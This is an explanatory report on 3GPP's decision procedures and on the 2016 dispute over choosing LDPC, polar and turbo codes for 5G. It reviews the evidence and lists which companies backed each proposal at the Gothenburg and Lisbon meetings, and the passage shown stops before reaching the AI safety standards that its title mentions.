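# The 5G standards disputes at 3GPP and what they imply for US–China rivalry over AI safety standards

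## How does 3GPP decide what goes into a mobile standard?

The 3rd Generation Partnership Project (3GPP) is a group of regional standards bodies in which companies write the specifications for mobile networks, from 3G to the coming 6G. In 2016 one of its working groups chose the error-correcting codes for 5G. The Chinese equipment maker Huawei backed one of the candidates, and politicians and analysts have since treated the choice as a leading example of Chinese influence over technical standards. The episode also bears on the newer question of whether US–China rivalry will shape AI safety standards in a similar way. How good an example it is depends a good deal on how 3GPP makes decisions.

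### Standards and the patents in them

A technical standard is a written agreement on how products must behave so that equipment from different makers works together. A phone and the base station it connects to usually come from different companies, so both must follow the same rules for how to format messages, when to transmit and which code protects the data from noise. In the United States in the 2000s, many phones sold for Verizon's network could not connect to AT&T's because the two operators had built their networks on different technologies. With a single standard, a manufacturer can sell much the same handset everywhere, and a traveller can use it abroad.

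Companies patent many of the methods that end up in a standard. A standard-essential patent is one that anyone who implements the standard necessarily uses and so must license. Suppose a specification prescribes company A's method of packing data instead of company B's. Every maker of phones for that network then needs a licence for A's patent and none needs one for B's, so the two companies' income from these patents differs greatly even if their methods differed by only a few per cent in performance. *Global Rivalry over Leadership in ICT Standardization*, Baron and Kanevskaia's study of how standards bodies govern themselves, notes that a specification can also give some firms' products a competitive advantage.

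Under the Working Procedures of 3GPP (2026), companies should declare as early as possible any patents they believe are essential or potentially essential to a standard. The regional bodies should encourage them to license these patents on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory terms. Such terms limit the price of the technology but do not make it free. Large manufacturers also use their patents in negotiations to lower what they pay one another.

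### Partners, members and groups

3GPP dates from 1998 and is not a legal entity. Seven standards organisations run it jointly: ETSI in Europe, ATIS in the United States, CCSA in China, TTA in South Korea, TSDSI in India, and ARIB and TTC in Japan. A company can join only through one of the seven, which makes it an "individual member" of 3GPP with the right to send engineers to meetings and submit papers. A large corporate group can hold several memberships through subsidiaries and different regional partners. By late 2025, 856 companies and organisations belonged, according to 3GPP's *Calendar of Meetings*.

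A Project Co-ordination Group, in which each of the seven partners has one vote, sits above the technical groups. It monitors the timetable, hears appeals and amends the rules. Three plenary groups, called Technical Specification Groups, handle the engineering: one for the radio network (RAN), one for services and the overall system (SA), and one for the core network and terminals (CT). Each has working groups that do the detailed work, which the plenary group reviews and approves every March, June, September and December. RAN1, one of the radio working groups, is responsible for the physical layer of the radio link, which includes error-correcting codes.

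3GPP's work involves around 2,000 delegates and some 100,000 contribution documents a year, with a staff of 20 to coordinate the meetings, according to *Third Generation Partnership Project (3GPP)*, a page by ETSI, the partner that supplies the secretariat.

### From proposal to specification

A company that wants the next generation of phones to use a new code first needs a study item, which is a mandate from the plenary group to examine the subject. A proposal for new work must name at least four supporting members who commit to contributing to it. Each membership counts separately, so a corporate group with four or more could in principle supply all the names itself. A study ends in a Technical Report, which is mainly informative, and the binding text comes later in a Technical Specification.

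3GPP groups its output into numbered releases, and the work from study to specification can span two of them. For 6G, 3GPP is doing the first studies in Release 20 to prepare for specifications in Release 21. The study of the 6G system architecture was approved in June 2025.

Once the study is open, companies submit contributions, the technical papers that a meeting works on. Each paper's number shows which group received it and in what year, so one starting with R1-16 went to RAN1 in 2016. *How a 3GPP meeting decides, and the word it decides in* explains that a meeting rules on documents, not topics, and gives each document a single status word from a fixed list. More papers can arrive during the meeting. An analyst who attended the four-day radio plenary of June 2017 reported in RCR Wireless' *3GPP Fun Facts (Part 2)* (2017) that submissions grew from 536 to 657 by the end.

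Much of the argument over radio technology relies on simulations. Companies' results are comparable only if they model the same conditions, so the group first agrees on assumptions such as message length, the number of redundant bits protecting each message, and the type of noise. Each company then runs its own software and reports results such as how strong a signal each error-correcting code needs before only one block in a hundred fails. Shared assumptions limit how much a company can favour its preferred code, but it still chooses which decoder design to model and makes its own estimate of chip area. The choice of assumptions can also affect the comparison, since a code that does well on short messages looks better the more short messages the group tests.

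If delegates still disagree once the results are in, they negotiate outside the formal session. They usually produce a "way forward", a short proposal in which several companies jointly ask the group to agree on a decision. The chair can see from the signatures where support lies, but nothing in the Working Procedures gives the number of signatures formal weight.

If the chair finds consensus, the meeting report records the agreement and an editor turns it into specification text for the plenary to approve. Later corrections go through change requests, which also need approval. The seven partners then publish the result as regional or national standards, and 3GPP urges them not to change the technical parts.

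### Consensus and votes

3GPP defines consensus as general agreement, not necessarily unanimous, without "sustained opposition to substantial issues by any important part of the concerned interest". The definition sets no numerical threshold. A company that keeps objecting can hold up a decision if it counts as an important part of the industry and its complaint is substantial, and both are matters of judgement. A determined minority of large firms therefore has bargaining power, and the easiest way to end its opposition is often a package that gives each side something.

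Standards bodies also have outside reasons to work by consensus. Nottingham, an engineer with long experience of internet standards, points out that US procurement policy, the EU's regulation on standardisation and the World Trade Organization's recommendations all favour standards reached by consensus.

If consensus fails, the chair can call a vote. A proposal passes with 71% of the votes cast, not counting abstentions, and at least 30% of the members entitled to vote must take part. Each of them has one vote, but members who stop attending meetings lose the right to vote until they earn it back by attending. (Baron and Kanevskaia, by analogy with ETSI's rules, describe votes in partnerships of this type as typically weighted by a company's size and financial contribution, but 3GPP's own rules contain no such weighting.) The high threshold means that a contest between two technologies can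 end in deadlock. If 200 votes are cast, 142 must be in favour, so 59 opponents can block a proposal. If 120 members prefer one code and 80 prefer another, neither code can win unless some members change their votes.

A corporate group with several memberships has several votes, but in 2024 3GPP capped these at 16 per ballot, with no more than eight through the same regional partner. In the 200-vote example, 16 votes are 8% of the total, far fewer than the group would need to block a proposal alone. No such cap existed in 2016. The 71% threshold is older than the cap, and the rule book's change history lists no changes to it since 2016.

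In 2009, 3GPP added the working agreement to its rules as a step between consensus and a formal vote. When a substantial majority backs an approach and a small minority will not give way, the chair can declare the majority's choice a working agreement, and work continues on that basis. Any member may challenge it up to seven days before a designated later meeting. A challenge forces a vote, and if fewer than 71% support the agreement, the group must undo every change based on it.

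3GPP's public register, *TSG Working Agreements*, has 60 entries from 2011 to August 2024. Most took effect because nobody challenged them. Members voted on eight, not counting one duplicate entry, and overturned five. The objections raised in a meeting can be a poor guide to the vote. In March 2019 the radio plenary approved three change requests over the sustained objection of two companies, but a vote at the next plenary fell short of the 71% needed to uphold the agreement. Either other members had doubts they hadn't voiced, or the two objectors controlled many memberships and proxies.

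3GPP rarely votes on technical questions. Its *Elections and Technical Votes* lists every ballot from March 2021 to May 2025, and only 17 concern technical questions; the others are elections of chairs and vice-chairs. None of the 17 took place in a radio group. Voting is therefore a last resort in a body that handles some 100,000 papers a year, though the prospect of a vote can still influence a negotiation. Relying on consensus causes problems as meetings grow. In May 2026, according to ARIB's *3GPP PCG#56/OP#55会合概要報告* (2026), a 3GPP group on efficiency discussed remedies for problems with meeting size, consensus decision-making and the complexity of the specifications.

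### What a chair can and cannot do

The chair has influence because so much rests on the chair's judgement. The chair draws up the agenda, decides whether consensus exists and whether to call a vote or declare a working agreement, and words the question. For a choice between two options, the rules require two yes-or-no votes, and the chair picks the order. The order can decide the outcome, because if 71% of members could accept either option, the one put to a vote first wins. Baron and Kanevskaia note that chairs in some standards bodies have been able to delay or even stall a discussion, and they regard the position as highly advantageous for a company.

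The chair's power also has considerable limits. A chair cannot adopt a proposal that the members have voted down, and the plenary must still approve whatever the working group produces. A member who opposes a chair's ruling on a vote may appeal to the Project Co-ordination Group, although the ruling stands in the meantime. A member who suspects the chair of bias can have the objection recorded in the minutes and take it to the same body. The group holds a secret ballot on dismissing the chair if 30% of its members ask for one, and dismissal again needs 71%.

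Chairs are elected by secret ballot for two-year terms. They can normally serve two terms in a row, and can serve more only if no rival comes forward by a deadline. They must act impartially, but each candidate needs a letter of support from the member company they represent, which usually has a stake in the outcome. This sometimes leads to complaints. Baron and Kanevskaia cite *TruePosition v. Ericsson*, a US antitrust suit of 2011–12 in which a maker of phone-location technology alleged that competitors had used their positions as chairs at 3GPP to keep its method out of the 4G standard. In 2014, 3GPP added antitrust requirements for its officials to its rules.

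3GPP also tries to distribute leadership posts among regions and companies. A chair and the vice-chairs should not come from the same region or corporate group unless nobody else is available. Under rules from 2025, no more than two of a working group's three leaders may have the same home partner (CCSA for most Chinese firms, for instance). After four consecutive years with two leaders from the same partner, the group must go four years with at most one from that partner. Both of these limits do not apply if there is no other candidate.

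### Companies, countries and individuals

Nationality enters 3GPP's rules through these limits on posts and through the regional partners, but it plays no part in technical votes. *Promoting 5G and Future Technology Development by Supporting Global Standards* (Brown, 2020) reports 3GPP's position that delegates represent companies, not themselves or their regions. Government agencies can also join, and the US Department of Defense and the Federal Communications Commission take part through ATIS. Brown describes the US government's role, however, as closer to that of an observer and convener.

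In other international standards bodies, countries vote. In the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), each country sends a national committee, which is supposed to bring a position that its domestic industry has agreed on. In the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a United Nations agency with 193 member states, governments negotiate and vote, and an ambassador represents the United States. Companies may also join the ITU, with somewhat different rights. Baron and Kanevskaia consider bodies that give countries equal votes especially prone to lobbying and vote-packing, because a country's vote need not reflect how much it contributes to a standard or uses it.

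In a third tradition, the participants are individual engineers. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes the internet's core protocols, has no formal membership, so, as Nottingham observes, nobody could say who was entitled to vote. Its chairs look instead for "rough consensus". This requires more than a bare majority, but chairs may declare it while someone still objects, according to *How the IETF works*. The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), which develops the Wi-Fi standard, does have voting members. Those in its Wi-Fi group elect their chair by simple majority, and candidates need no letter from an employer.

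Employers still matter in these bodies because they send their staff to the meetings, and most chairs and editors are volunteers who work for companies with an interest in the result. In 2016 IEEE investigated a complaint of dominance in the group writing a new version of Wi-Fi.

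## What were the rival error-correcting codes, and which was better?

In 2016 RAN1 had three main candidates for the 5G data channel, which carries the user's traffic: turbo codes, already used in 3G and 4G; low-density parity-check (LDPC) codes, used in Wi-Fi; and polar codes, not yet used in any commercial product. For the control channel, which carries the short messages that tell a device how to send and receive, 4G's older convolutional code was also a candidate. All four add redundant bits to a message so the receiver can correct errors. They differ in how well they correct errors at different message lengths and in how much their decoders cost to build and run.

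### Noise and Shannon's limit

Noise, interference and fading distort radio signals, so the receiver misreads some of the bits. Repetition is the simplest remedy, but a poor one. Suppose noise flips one bit in four. If the transmitter sends every bit three times and the receiver takes the majority, about 16% of the bits still come out wrong. Sending five copies reduces this to about 10%, but takes five times as much airtime as sending each bit once.

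In 1948 the American mathematician Claude Shannon proved that far better codes exist. Every noisy channel has a capacity, the highest rate at which it can carry information. A suitable code can make errors as rare as anyone wants at any rate below capacity, but not above it. The channel that flips one bit in four has a capacity of about 0.19 message bits per transmitted bit. So fewer than six transmitted bits per message bit are enough in principle for almost error-free communication, if the code works on long blocks instead of single bits. Shannon's proof gives no way to construct such codes, as Austin explains in *Transmitting Data with Polar Codes*. Coding theorists spent the following decades looking for codes that come close to the limit and that a cheap chip can decode.

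Engineers describe a code by its rate, the share of transmitted bits that carry the message. A rate of 1/3 means two redundant bits for every message bit, which suits a weak signal, while a rate of 8/9 suits a strong one. Engineers compare two codes by the signal strength, in decibels (dB), that each needs to reach the same block error rate. A code that is 1 dB better needs about 20% less power, and one that is 3 dB better needs half as much.

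The 5G comparison also covered hardware. *Observations on channel codes for NR eMBB data* (2016), submitted by the British decoder designer AccelerComm and six other companies, lists the criteria as error rate, throughput, delay, and throughput per unit of chip area and of energy. A code also had to work over a wide range of block lengths and rates, and with retransmissions in which the sender adds more redundant bits after a failed attempt. The target peak download speed was 20 gigabits per second.

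### Turbo and LDPC codes

A turbo encoder processes the message twice, once in its original order and once shuffled, and adds redundant bits from each pass. The decoder has two halves, one for each pass. The first estimates how likely each bit is to be a 0 or a 1, the second refines these estimates using its own redundant bits, and the result goes back to the first. The estimates usually settle after about eight rounds. Shuffling helps because a run of damaged bits that one half of the decoder cannot correct is spread across the block for the other half.

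Turbo codes are easy to adapt. The 4G version has 188 shuffling patterns for messages of 40 to 6,144 bits, according to AccelerComm's *Complementary turbo and LDPC codes for NR* (2016), and it reaches other rates by leaving out or repeating redundant bits. Their weakness is speed, because each half of the decoder works through the block step by step. Designers can split the block into windows and process them in parallel, but very short windows worsen the error rate.

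LDPC codes use parity checks. A parity check is a rule that a certain group of bits must contain an even number of ones, so a single missing bit can be worked out from the others. For example, a message might have three bits, a, b and c, and two redundant bits, p and q. The bit p is chosen to make the group a, b, p even, and q does the same for b, c, q. If a and b are both lost, the first check has two unknowns and can't recover either. The second check gives b, and the first can then give a. A real LDPC code has thousands of bits and checks, with only a few bits in most checks (hence "low-density"). A noisy signal leaves bits doubtful instead of missing, so the decoder works with probabilities, but each round of checks still improves the estimates for the next.

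Within a round, many checks do not depend on one another, so a chip can compute them at the same time. The designers of the 5G code used this by building each block from many connected copies of one of two small templates, as *An overview of channel coding for 5G NR cellular communications* (Bae, Abotabl and colleagues, 2019) describes. The larger template has 22 columns for message bits, and 384 copies give the largest block, 8,448 bits. A decoder can process the matching parts of all copies simultaneously, so with enough parallel hardware a long block takes no longer to decode than a short one.

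The American engineer Robert Gallager proposed LDPC codes in 1962, when no hardware could decode them effectively. According to *Demystifying 5G Polar and LDPC Codes* (2025), researchers largely ignored them until 1996, after turbo codes had shown how powerful iterative decoding could be. By 2016, LDPC codes were part of standards for Wi-Fi, satellite television and fast Ethernet.

LDPC codes also have a weakness at low rates. An LDPC decoder recovers every transmitted bit, including the redundant ones, and only then extracts the message. At a rate of 1/3 it must process three bits for each message bit, so its useful throughput falls and each message bit takes more computation. A turbo decoder recovers the message bits directly and keeps roughly the same throughput at any rate. Mobile networks often run at low rates. AccelerComm cited measurements by the French operator Orange from 1,000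 urban base stations, where three-quarters of the usage was at rates of 0.6 or below.

### Polar codes

The Turkish information theorist Erdal Arıkan invented polar codes when he found a way to turn many copies of a mediocre channel into a mix of very good and very bad ones. The easiest case is a channel that loses half its bits, where the receiver knows which ones are missing.

A sender has two message bits, u1 and u2, and a channel that loses each transmission with probability 0.5. It first sends their sum, u1 + u2 (where 1 + 1 = 0), and then sends u2 by itself. The receiver needs both transmissions to work out u1, so it loses u1 with probability 1 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75. If the receiver already has u1, it can get u2 from either transmission, directly from the second or by subtracting u1 from the first. It then loses u2 only if both are missing, which has probability 0.25. The average loss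 is still 0.5, but u1 now in effect travels over a worse channel than before and u2 over a better one.

The same step can be repeated on the resulting channels. It turns any two channels that each lose a share e of their bits into one that loses 2e − e² and one that loses e². Two copies of the 0.75 channel become channels that lose 0.9375 and 0.5625 of their bits, and two copies of the 0.25 channel become channels that lose 0.4375 and 0.0625. A third step gives eight channels.

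| Uses of the original channel | Share of bits lost at each position |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.75, 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.9375, 0.5625, 0.4375, 0.0625 |
| 8 | 0.996, 0.879, 0.809, 0.316, 0.684, 0.191, 0.121, 0.004 |

The encoder puts message bits on the good positions and fixed values, usually zeros, on the bad ones. The receiver knows these "frozen" bits in advance, so it does not matter that the channel would lose them. With eight positions and a four-bit message, the message goes on positions 4, 6, 7 and 8. The decoder works through the positions in order and uses each decoded bit to help decode the next, so it already has u1 when it reaches u2.

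Arıkan (2008) proved in *Channel polarization* that as the number of positions grows, nearly all of them become either almost perfect or almost useless, and the almost perfect share approaches the capacity of the original channel. The proof covers all channels with two input symbols and no memory. Sending data only on the almost perfect positions therefore approaches Shannon's limit, and encoding and decoding a block of N bits takes work proportional to only N log N. Tal and Vardy (2012) described polar codes in *List Decoding of Polar Codes* as the only family then known to combine an explicit construction, efficient encoding and decoding, and a proof that they reach capacity.

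The proof, however, concerns very long blocks. After three steps in the example, the worst position carrying data still loses 32% of its bits, and even with a thousand positions some remain mediocre. Tal and Vardy called the performance at short and moderate lengths disappointing. They traced it to both the code itself and the decoder, which settles each bit before moving on and cannot undo a mistake.

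To remedy the first, they let the decoder keep a list of candidates. At each message bit, it continues with both possible values instead of choosing one, which doubles the number of candidates. Once there are more than a set number, such as eight or 32, it drops the least likely. With a list of 32, the decoder performed close to the best possible decoder, but the code still performed worse than good LDPC codes.

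Tal and Vardy then noticed that when the decoder failed, the correct message was often on the final list, but another candidate looked more likely. So they added a checksum, a few bits computed from the message and normally used to detect errors, and had the decoder pick the most likely candidate whose checksum was right. With a list of 32 and a 16-bit checksum, a 2,048-bit polar code performed about as well as the 2,304-bit LDPC code of WiMAX, a wireless broadband standard. They acknowledged that better LDPC codes of that length existed, but at 1,024 bits and a rate of 1/2, their code was slightly better than any other that they knew of.

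The improvement made decoding slower. A list of eight takes roughly as much computation as running the basic decoder eight times, and the decoder still has to go through the message bits largely one after another. Sarkis, Giard and colleagues (2015), in *Fast List Decoders for Polar Codes*, put the slowdown in practical implementations at about a factor of ten. Their software decoder made up most of that slowdown and was faster than any published software decoder for LDPC codes at comparable error rates. But phones decode in dedicated hardware, so this result did not settle whether a polar decoder would be competitive there.

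Checking several candidates also makes the checksum less able to detect errors. A wrong message passes a 24-bit checksum by chance about once in 2²⁴ cases. If the decoder tries eight candidates, the chance rises to as much as one in 2²¹, and restoring the original protection takes three more bits. Those bits add noticeable overhead to a control message of a few dozen bits, though they are negligible on a long message.

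### The evidence filed in 2016

By its May 2016 meeting, RAN1 had observed that all three codes had comparable error rates on long blocks. Simulations of short blocks gave conflicting results, and the companies that ran them usually favoured one of the codes.

At the August meeting, Huawei and its co-signers claimed that for messages of about 80 to 1,000 bits, polar codes were up to 1 dB better than LDPC codes, 0.5 to 1 dB better than turbo codes and more than about 2 dB better than 4G's convolutional code. A gain of 1 dB is substantial because these designs all come fairly close to the theoretical limit. But the figures came from supporters of polar codes, and the rival LDPC designs were not final. Huawei noted in its proposal that the LDPC code in the comparison could not match every message length to the exact bit.

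Supporters of the convolutional code, including Ericsson and Nokia, replied that it outperformed the other codes for 10 to 100 bits. Control messages are often that short, so this claim directly challenged the proposal to use polar codes for the control channel. The polar side answered that its code was 1.5 dB better when both decoders were equally complex, and that its advantage grew with message length. Much depends on what counts as equal, because the convolutional decoder can also keep a list of candidates, which improves its error rate but makes it more complex. A company that models a plain convolutional decoder against a polar decoder with a list will therefore find a larger advantage for the polar code than one that gives both decoders lists.

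The contributions favored LDPC codes more clearly on hardware. Qualcomm, Intel, Nokia, InterDigital and the Chinese manufacturer ZTE each reported that at high throughput LDPC codes were less complex to implement than both turbo and polar codes. Samsung and MediaTek found them better than turbo codes. Ericsson found that an LDPC decoder for a limited set of block lengths and rates beat a turbo decoder, but that a flexible one was only comparable and a polar list decoder was a little worse than turbo. No company's estimate is neutral, but these firms did not all want the same outcome. ZTE, for example, later supported a role for polar codes.

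By October the group had agreed on a written set of observations, which AccelerComm's *WF on channel codes for NR eMBB data* (2016) quotes. Because the group agreed on the wording, it carries more weight than any one company's paper. The observations describe polar codes as "implementable, although there are currently no commercial implementations", and record concerns about how much throughput a polar decoder could deliver per unit of chip area and energy. They also record doubts about whether a single LDPC decoder could be small, efficient and flexible while still reaching the peak data rate. Turbo codes were flexible enough but too slow.

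AccelerComm, which wanted 5G to combine LDPC with turbo codes, made the most detailed case against polar codes. AccelerComm's *On the maturity of polar decoders* (2016) surveys 156 decoder designs from academic publications. None used a list longer than 16, and none with any flexibility used a list longer than four. Only two of the publications reported designs faster than 20 gigabits per second, and neither design used a list at all. The contribution then compares one leading chip design of each kind, all three in 90-nanometre technology:

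| Decoder design | Throughput per mm² at a high rate (Mbit/s) | At rate 1/2 | At rate 1/3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turbo (2014) | 115 | 153 | 167 |
| LDPC (2013) | 154–354 | 62–138 | no figure |
| Polar (2016) | 167 | 93 | 62 |

The high code rates range from 0.83 for LDPC to 0.95 for turbo. At these rates the polar design beats the turbo design and falls within the LDPC range, but at low rates turbo is far ahead. The table makes the polar design look better than it was. The polar design supported only one block length, and with a list size of at most four it corrected fewer errors than the other two. Its figures were also estimated before chip layout, when estimates tend to be optimistic. AccelerComm concluded that RAN1 should stop considering polar codes for 5G.

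That conclusion goes further than the survey supports. Polar codes were eight years old, and most of the published designs were academic demonstrations not built for a phone standard, so the lack of a flexible decoder showed that the technology was immature, not that such a decoder was impossible. Within weeks Huawei presented a chip that handled many combinations of message length, rate and list size. AccelerComm's *On the hardware implementation of channel decoders for short block lengths* (2016), a contribution to the November meeting, reports that the chip reached up to 13.4 gigabits per second per square millimetre, though only at its highest rate, with its longest block and a list size of two. For messages of up to 1,024 bits, the largest list size it could use at every rate was four. AccelerComm calculated that several turbo chips would do better if rebuilt in the same 14-nanometre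 technology. No one had built those versions, so AccelerComm was comparing a real polar chip with extrapolated figures for turbo chips.

The same contribution gives formulas for the number of arithmetic operations in each decoder, and the results are more favorable to polar codes than its conclusions are. For a 1,024-bit message at a rate of 1/6, the formulas give about 960 operations per message bit for a polar decoder with a list of eight, 1,600 for an improved turbo code and 6,250 for the LDPC code that Qualcomm had proposed. With a list of 32, the polar decoder would need well over twice as many operations as the turbo decoder. A chip that supports many lengths and rates also needs memory and wiring, and AccelerComm argued that these made flexible polar decoders larger than their arithmetic suggested. The LDPC result is more informative, because it shows how badly a code designed for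 fast data could suit short, heavily protected control messages.

### Later comparisons

Some of the best evidence from outside the companies appeared a few months after the decision. *Comparison of Polar Decoders with Existing Low-Density Parity-Check and Turbo Decoders* (Balatsoukas-Stimming, Giard and Burg, 2017) compares polar codes with the codes used in four existing standards. The researchers worked at EPFL, a Swiss technical university, with funding from Huawei.

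Polar codes did better against some rival codes than others. A 512-bit polar code with a list of only two matched the error rate of the 672-bit LDPC code in WiGig, a short-range wireless standard. A 1,024-bit polar code with a list of four beat the 2,048-bit LDPC code of 10-gigabit Ethernet at all but the very lowest error rates. At a rate of 1/2, a polar code with a list of eight was 0.5 dB worse than the longest Wi-Fi code, which was about twice as long. A 2,048-bit polar code was also 0.5 dB worse than 4G's turbo code at its maximum message length, when both were allowed one failed block in 100,000. The turbo code's lead was significantly larger at higher error rates, and mobile data channels normally operate at much higher error rates because they can retransmit failed blocks.

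On hardware, the researchers found that polar decoders able to match the other codes usually delivered less throughput for their chip area, mainly because they were slow rather than large. This agrees with what most companies had told RAN1, and it is more credible because it went against the sponsor's interest. The study is limited as a judgement on 5G because it did not compare polar codes with the LDPC code that 5G adopted, and the researchers found too few power measurements to compare energy use. It does weaken one of AccelerComm's premises, that polar codes need a list of 32 to compete. Lists of two to eight were enough to match or come close to the older codes, often with shorter blocks. For its 6G studies, which keep both codes, 3GPP asks companies to test lists of 4, 8 or 16, according to its *FL summary#1 for 6G channel coding*.

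Engineers also resolved some of the doubts of 2016 through design. In October 2016, AccelerComm expected a sufficiently flexible LDPC code to need around 100 separate sets of parity checks. The finished 5G code has about that many, from two templates with 51 permitted numbers of copies each. Bae and colleagues explain that these sets share so much structure that a few tables of numbers describe them all. They also explain that the encoder handles low rates by adding further redundant bits in an extension of the template. The decoder can ignore the parts of the extension that the sender did not use, so at high rates it works with a much smaller code.

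The 5G version of polar codes remedies their slow decoding by spreading part of the checksum through the message, so the decoder can stop early when the checks fail for every candidate on its list. This is particularly useful on the control channel, where a phone does not know in advance where in the signal its messages are. It tries to decode many possible places, most of which contain nothing for it. The concern about commercial products has also passed. AccelerComm, which had proposed dropping polar codes, now sells a polar decoder.

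### Which code suited which job

For large blocks of user data, LDPC was the best choice. Its decoder could run in parallel at speeds that turbo codes could not reach and that no polar decoder with a useful list size had reached, though it had no clear advantage in error rate. There was a good case for turbo codes at low rates, and 5G phones would contain a turbo decoder anyway to use 4G networks. But using turbo codes at low rates would have meant having two codes for user data, and LDPC could also handle those rates, though less efficiently.

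Polar codes were a strong candidate for control messages, where their drawbacks mattered less. The blocks are short and the control channel carries far less traffic than the data channel, so a slow decoder can keep up. Control messages also tend to use low rates, at which many positions are frozen and the decoder can skip much of the work. Bae and colleagues, all engineers at Samsung, which had argued for LDPC on the data channel, considered polar codes a reasonable choice for control messages. They pointed out that polar codes do not have an "error floor", a level below which some codes' error rates improve only slowly as the signal gets stronger. Polar codes' advantage over the convolutional code was less certain. Bae and colleagues say a 5G downlink control message is typically 70 to 80 bits before the checksum, which is within the range where Ericsson, Nokia and others had claimed the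 convolutional code was best.

The choice was hardest for short blocks of user data, up to about 1,000 bits. If Huawei's figures were right, polar codes could save up to 1 dB there, but every phone would need a polar decoder fast enough for user data alongside its LDPC decoder. Whether that was worthwhile depended on how often phones send such blocks, how much a better LDPC design could narrow the gap, and whether the control channel would require a polar decoder anyway. The companies also had to decide how much risk to accept with a code that nobody had yet sold in a product. Simulations could not settle that, and a company with a working prototype could reasonably see less risk than one without.

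## What happened at the three 2016 meetings?

RAN1's meeting in Gothenburg in August 2016 ended without a choice of codes for 5G mobile broadband, but with LDPC codes clearly ahead. In Lisbon in October, RAN1 agreed on LDPC for long blocks of user data. In Reno, Nevada, in November, it extended LDPC to short blocks and chose polar codes for control information, except for very short messages. RAN1 almost certainly made these decisions by consensus, though press accounts often describe the meetings as rounds of voting.

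The three meetings, which 3GPP numbers 86, 86bis and 87, dealt mainly with mobile broadband, the fast data service that phones use. 3GPP was also planning very reliable links with little delay, for uses such as factory control, and cheap connections for large numbers of sensors. It did not choose codes for those two services at any of the three meetings.

### Gothenburg, August

At the Gothenburg meeting, RAN1 dealt with 29 contributions and 12 ways forward on channel coding but did not have time to discuss another 56 contributions that companies had filed.

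Three of the ways forward made competing proposals for the data channel. Qualcomm's (R1-167999) proposed that RAN1 select LDPC. Huawei's (R1-168040) proposed only that RAN1 treat polar codes as a candidate for all three types of service. LG's (R1-168164) proposed 4G's turbo code for lower data rates and further study for higher ones.

| Based in | LDPC | Polar | Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | ZTE, Xiaomi, Oppo, Vivo, Potevio, Xinwei | Huawei, HiSilicon, China Mobile, China Unicom, Spreadtrum | CATT |
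| United States | Qualcomm, Intel, InterDigital, Verizon | – | – |
| India | Reliance Jio, Tejas Networks, CEWiT, IIT Hyderabad | – | – |
| South Korea | Samsung, KT, WILUS | – | LG |
| Japan | Sony, Sharp, KDDI | – | NEC |
| Taiwan | MediaTek, MTI | – | – |
| Finland | Nokia, Alcatel-Lucent Shanghai Bell | – | – |
| Germany, Italy, UK | – | Deutsche Telekom, Telecom Italia, Vodafone | – |
| Sweden, France | – | – | Ericsson, Orange, IMT |

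The table counts subsidiaries under their parent's country, so Alcatel-Lucent Shanghai Bell, which Nokia controlled, appears as Finnish. HiSilicon is Huawei's chip company.

Chinese companies were the largest national group behind LDPC, which the press later called the American code. Huawei's supporters were mostly network operators, three of them European. No US company signed for polar codes on the data channel, but only four signed for LDPC.

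The lists of names are not entirely reliable. 3GPP's document register for the meeting also lists Orange as a co-signatory of Huawei's paper, but at the meeting the paper carried a note that Orange did not support it. Orange had also signed in support of turbo codes. For the control channel, the register lists Orange on both rival proposals.

Those two proposals divided the companies differently. Ericsson, Nokia, LG, NEC, Orange and the French engineering school IMT wanted to keep 4G's convolutional code for control messages. Huawei's proposal for polar codes (R1-168042) had the support of much the same operators as its paper on data, plus the Taiwanese chip maker MediaTek and the US research company InterDigital, which had both signed in favour of LDPC for the data channel. So in August two companies from outside China already backed LDPC for data and polar codes for control messages, the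 combination that RAN1 adopted in November.

The group put off the decision on the data channel to Lisbon. According to the chairman's notes, which AccelerComm quotes, RAN1 would choose the code there and agree on the observations behind the choice. In the notes, companies were encouraged to supply missing details, "especially focusing on LDPC (in view of the situation in this meeting)". The remark may reflect Nokia's preference for LDPC, since a Nokia delegate chaired the channel coding sessions here and in Lisbon, but it also fits the signatures, with 24 for LDPC, eight for polar and six for turbo.

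### Lisbon, October

On 8 October, two days before the Lisbon meeting opened, Huawei (2016) announced a "breakthrough" in a field trial of polar codes. The trial used stationary and moving equipment and short and long packets. Such an announcement has no formal status in 3GPP, but it addressed the main complaint about polar codes, that nobody had used them in practice.

At the meeting itself, companies gathered behind four proposals for the data channel:

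- LDPC alone (R1-1610767, submitted by Samsung)
- LDPC with turbo codes (R1-1610604, from AccelerComm, Ericsson and others)
- LDPC for long blocks and polar codes for short ones (R1-1610607, with ZTE first among the signatories)
- polar codes alone (R1-1610668, submitted by Huawei)

| Based in | LDPC alone | LDPC + turbo | LDPC + polar | Polar alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 2 | 0 | 18 | 18 |
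| United States | 9 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| South Korea | 6 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| India | 5 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Taiwan | 2 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Japan | 3 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Finland | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| France | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Sweden | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| UK | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Germany | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Canada | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| United Arab Emirates | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 29 | 8 | 33 | 28 |

Some of these numbers are inflated because companies in the same corporate group signed separately. Huawei signed the two polar proposals along with its subsidiaries HiSilicon and Neul, the latter British, and TD Tech, a Beijing joint venture with Nokia listed as Chinese in the table. ZTE signed with its chip company and the phone brand Nubia, so two groups supplied seven of the 18 Chinese signatures on each paper. The two Chinese signatures for LDPC alone also came from one group, Lenovo and its US subsidiary Motorola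 Mobility.

The biggest change since Gothenburg was among the Chinese companies. All six that had signed for LDPC in August now signed both polar proposals, as did MediaTek and InterDigital. CATT, a Chinese state-owned research group, moved from turbo codes to polar codes alone. The other 16 supporters of LDPC stayed, and 13 more companies joined them, including Lenovo, SK Telecom and the US chip maker Xilinx. Of Huawei's European allies, only Deutsche Telekom signed again. Vodafone, Telecom Italia and China Mobile signed none of the four papers, though China Mobile submitted its own way forward late in the week.

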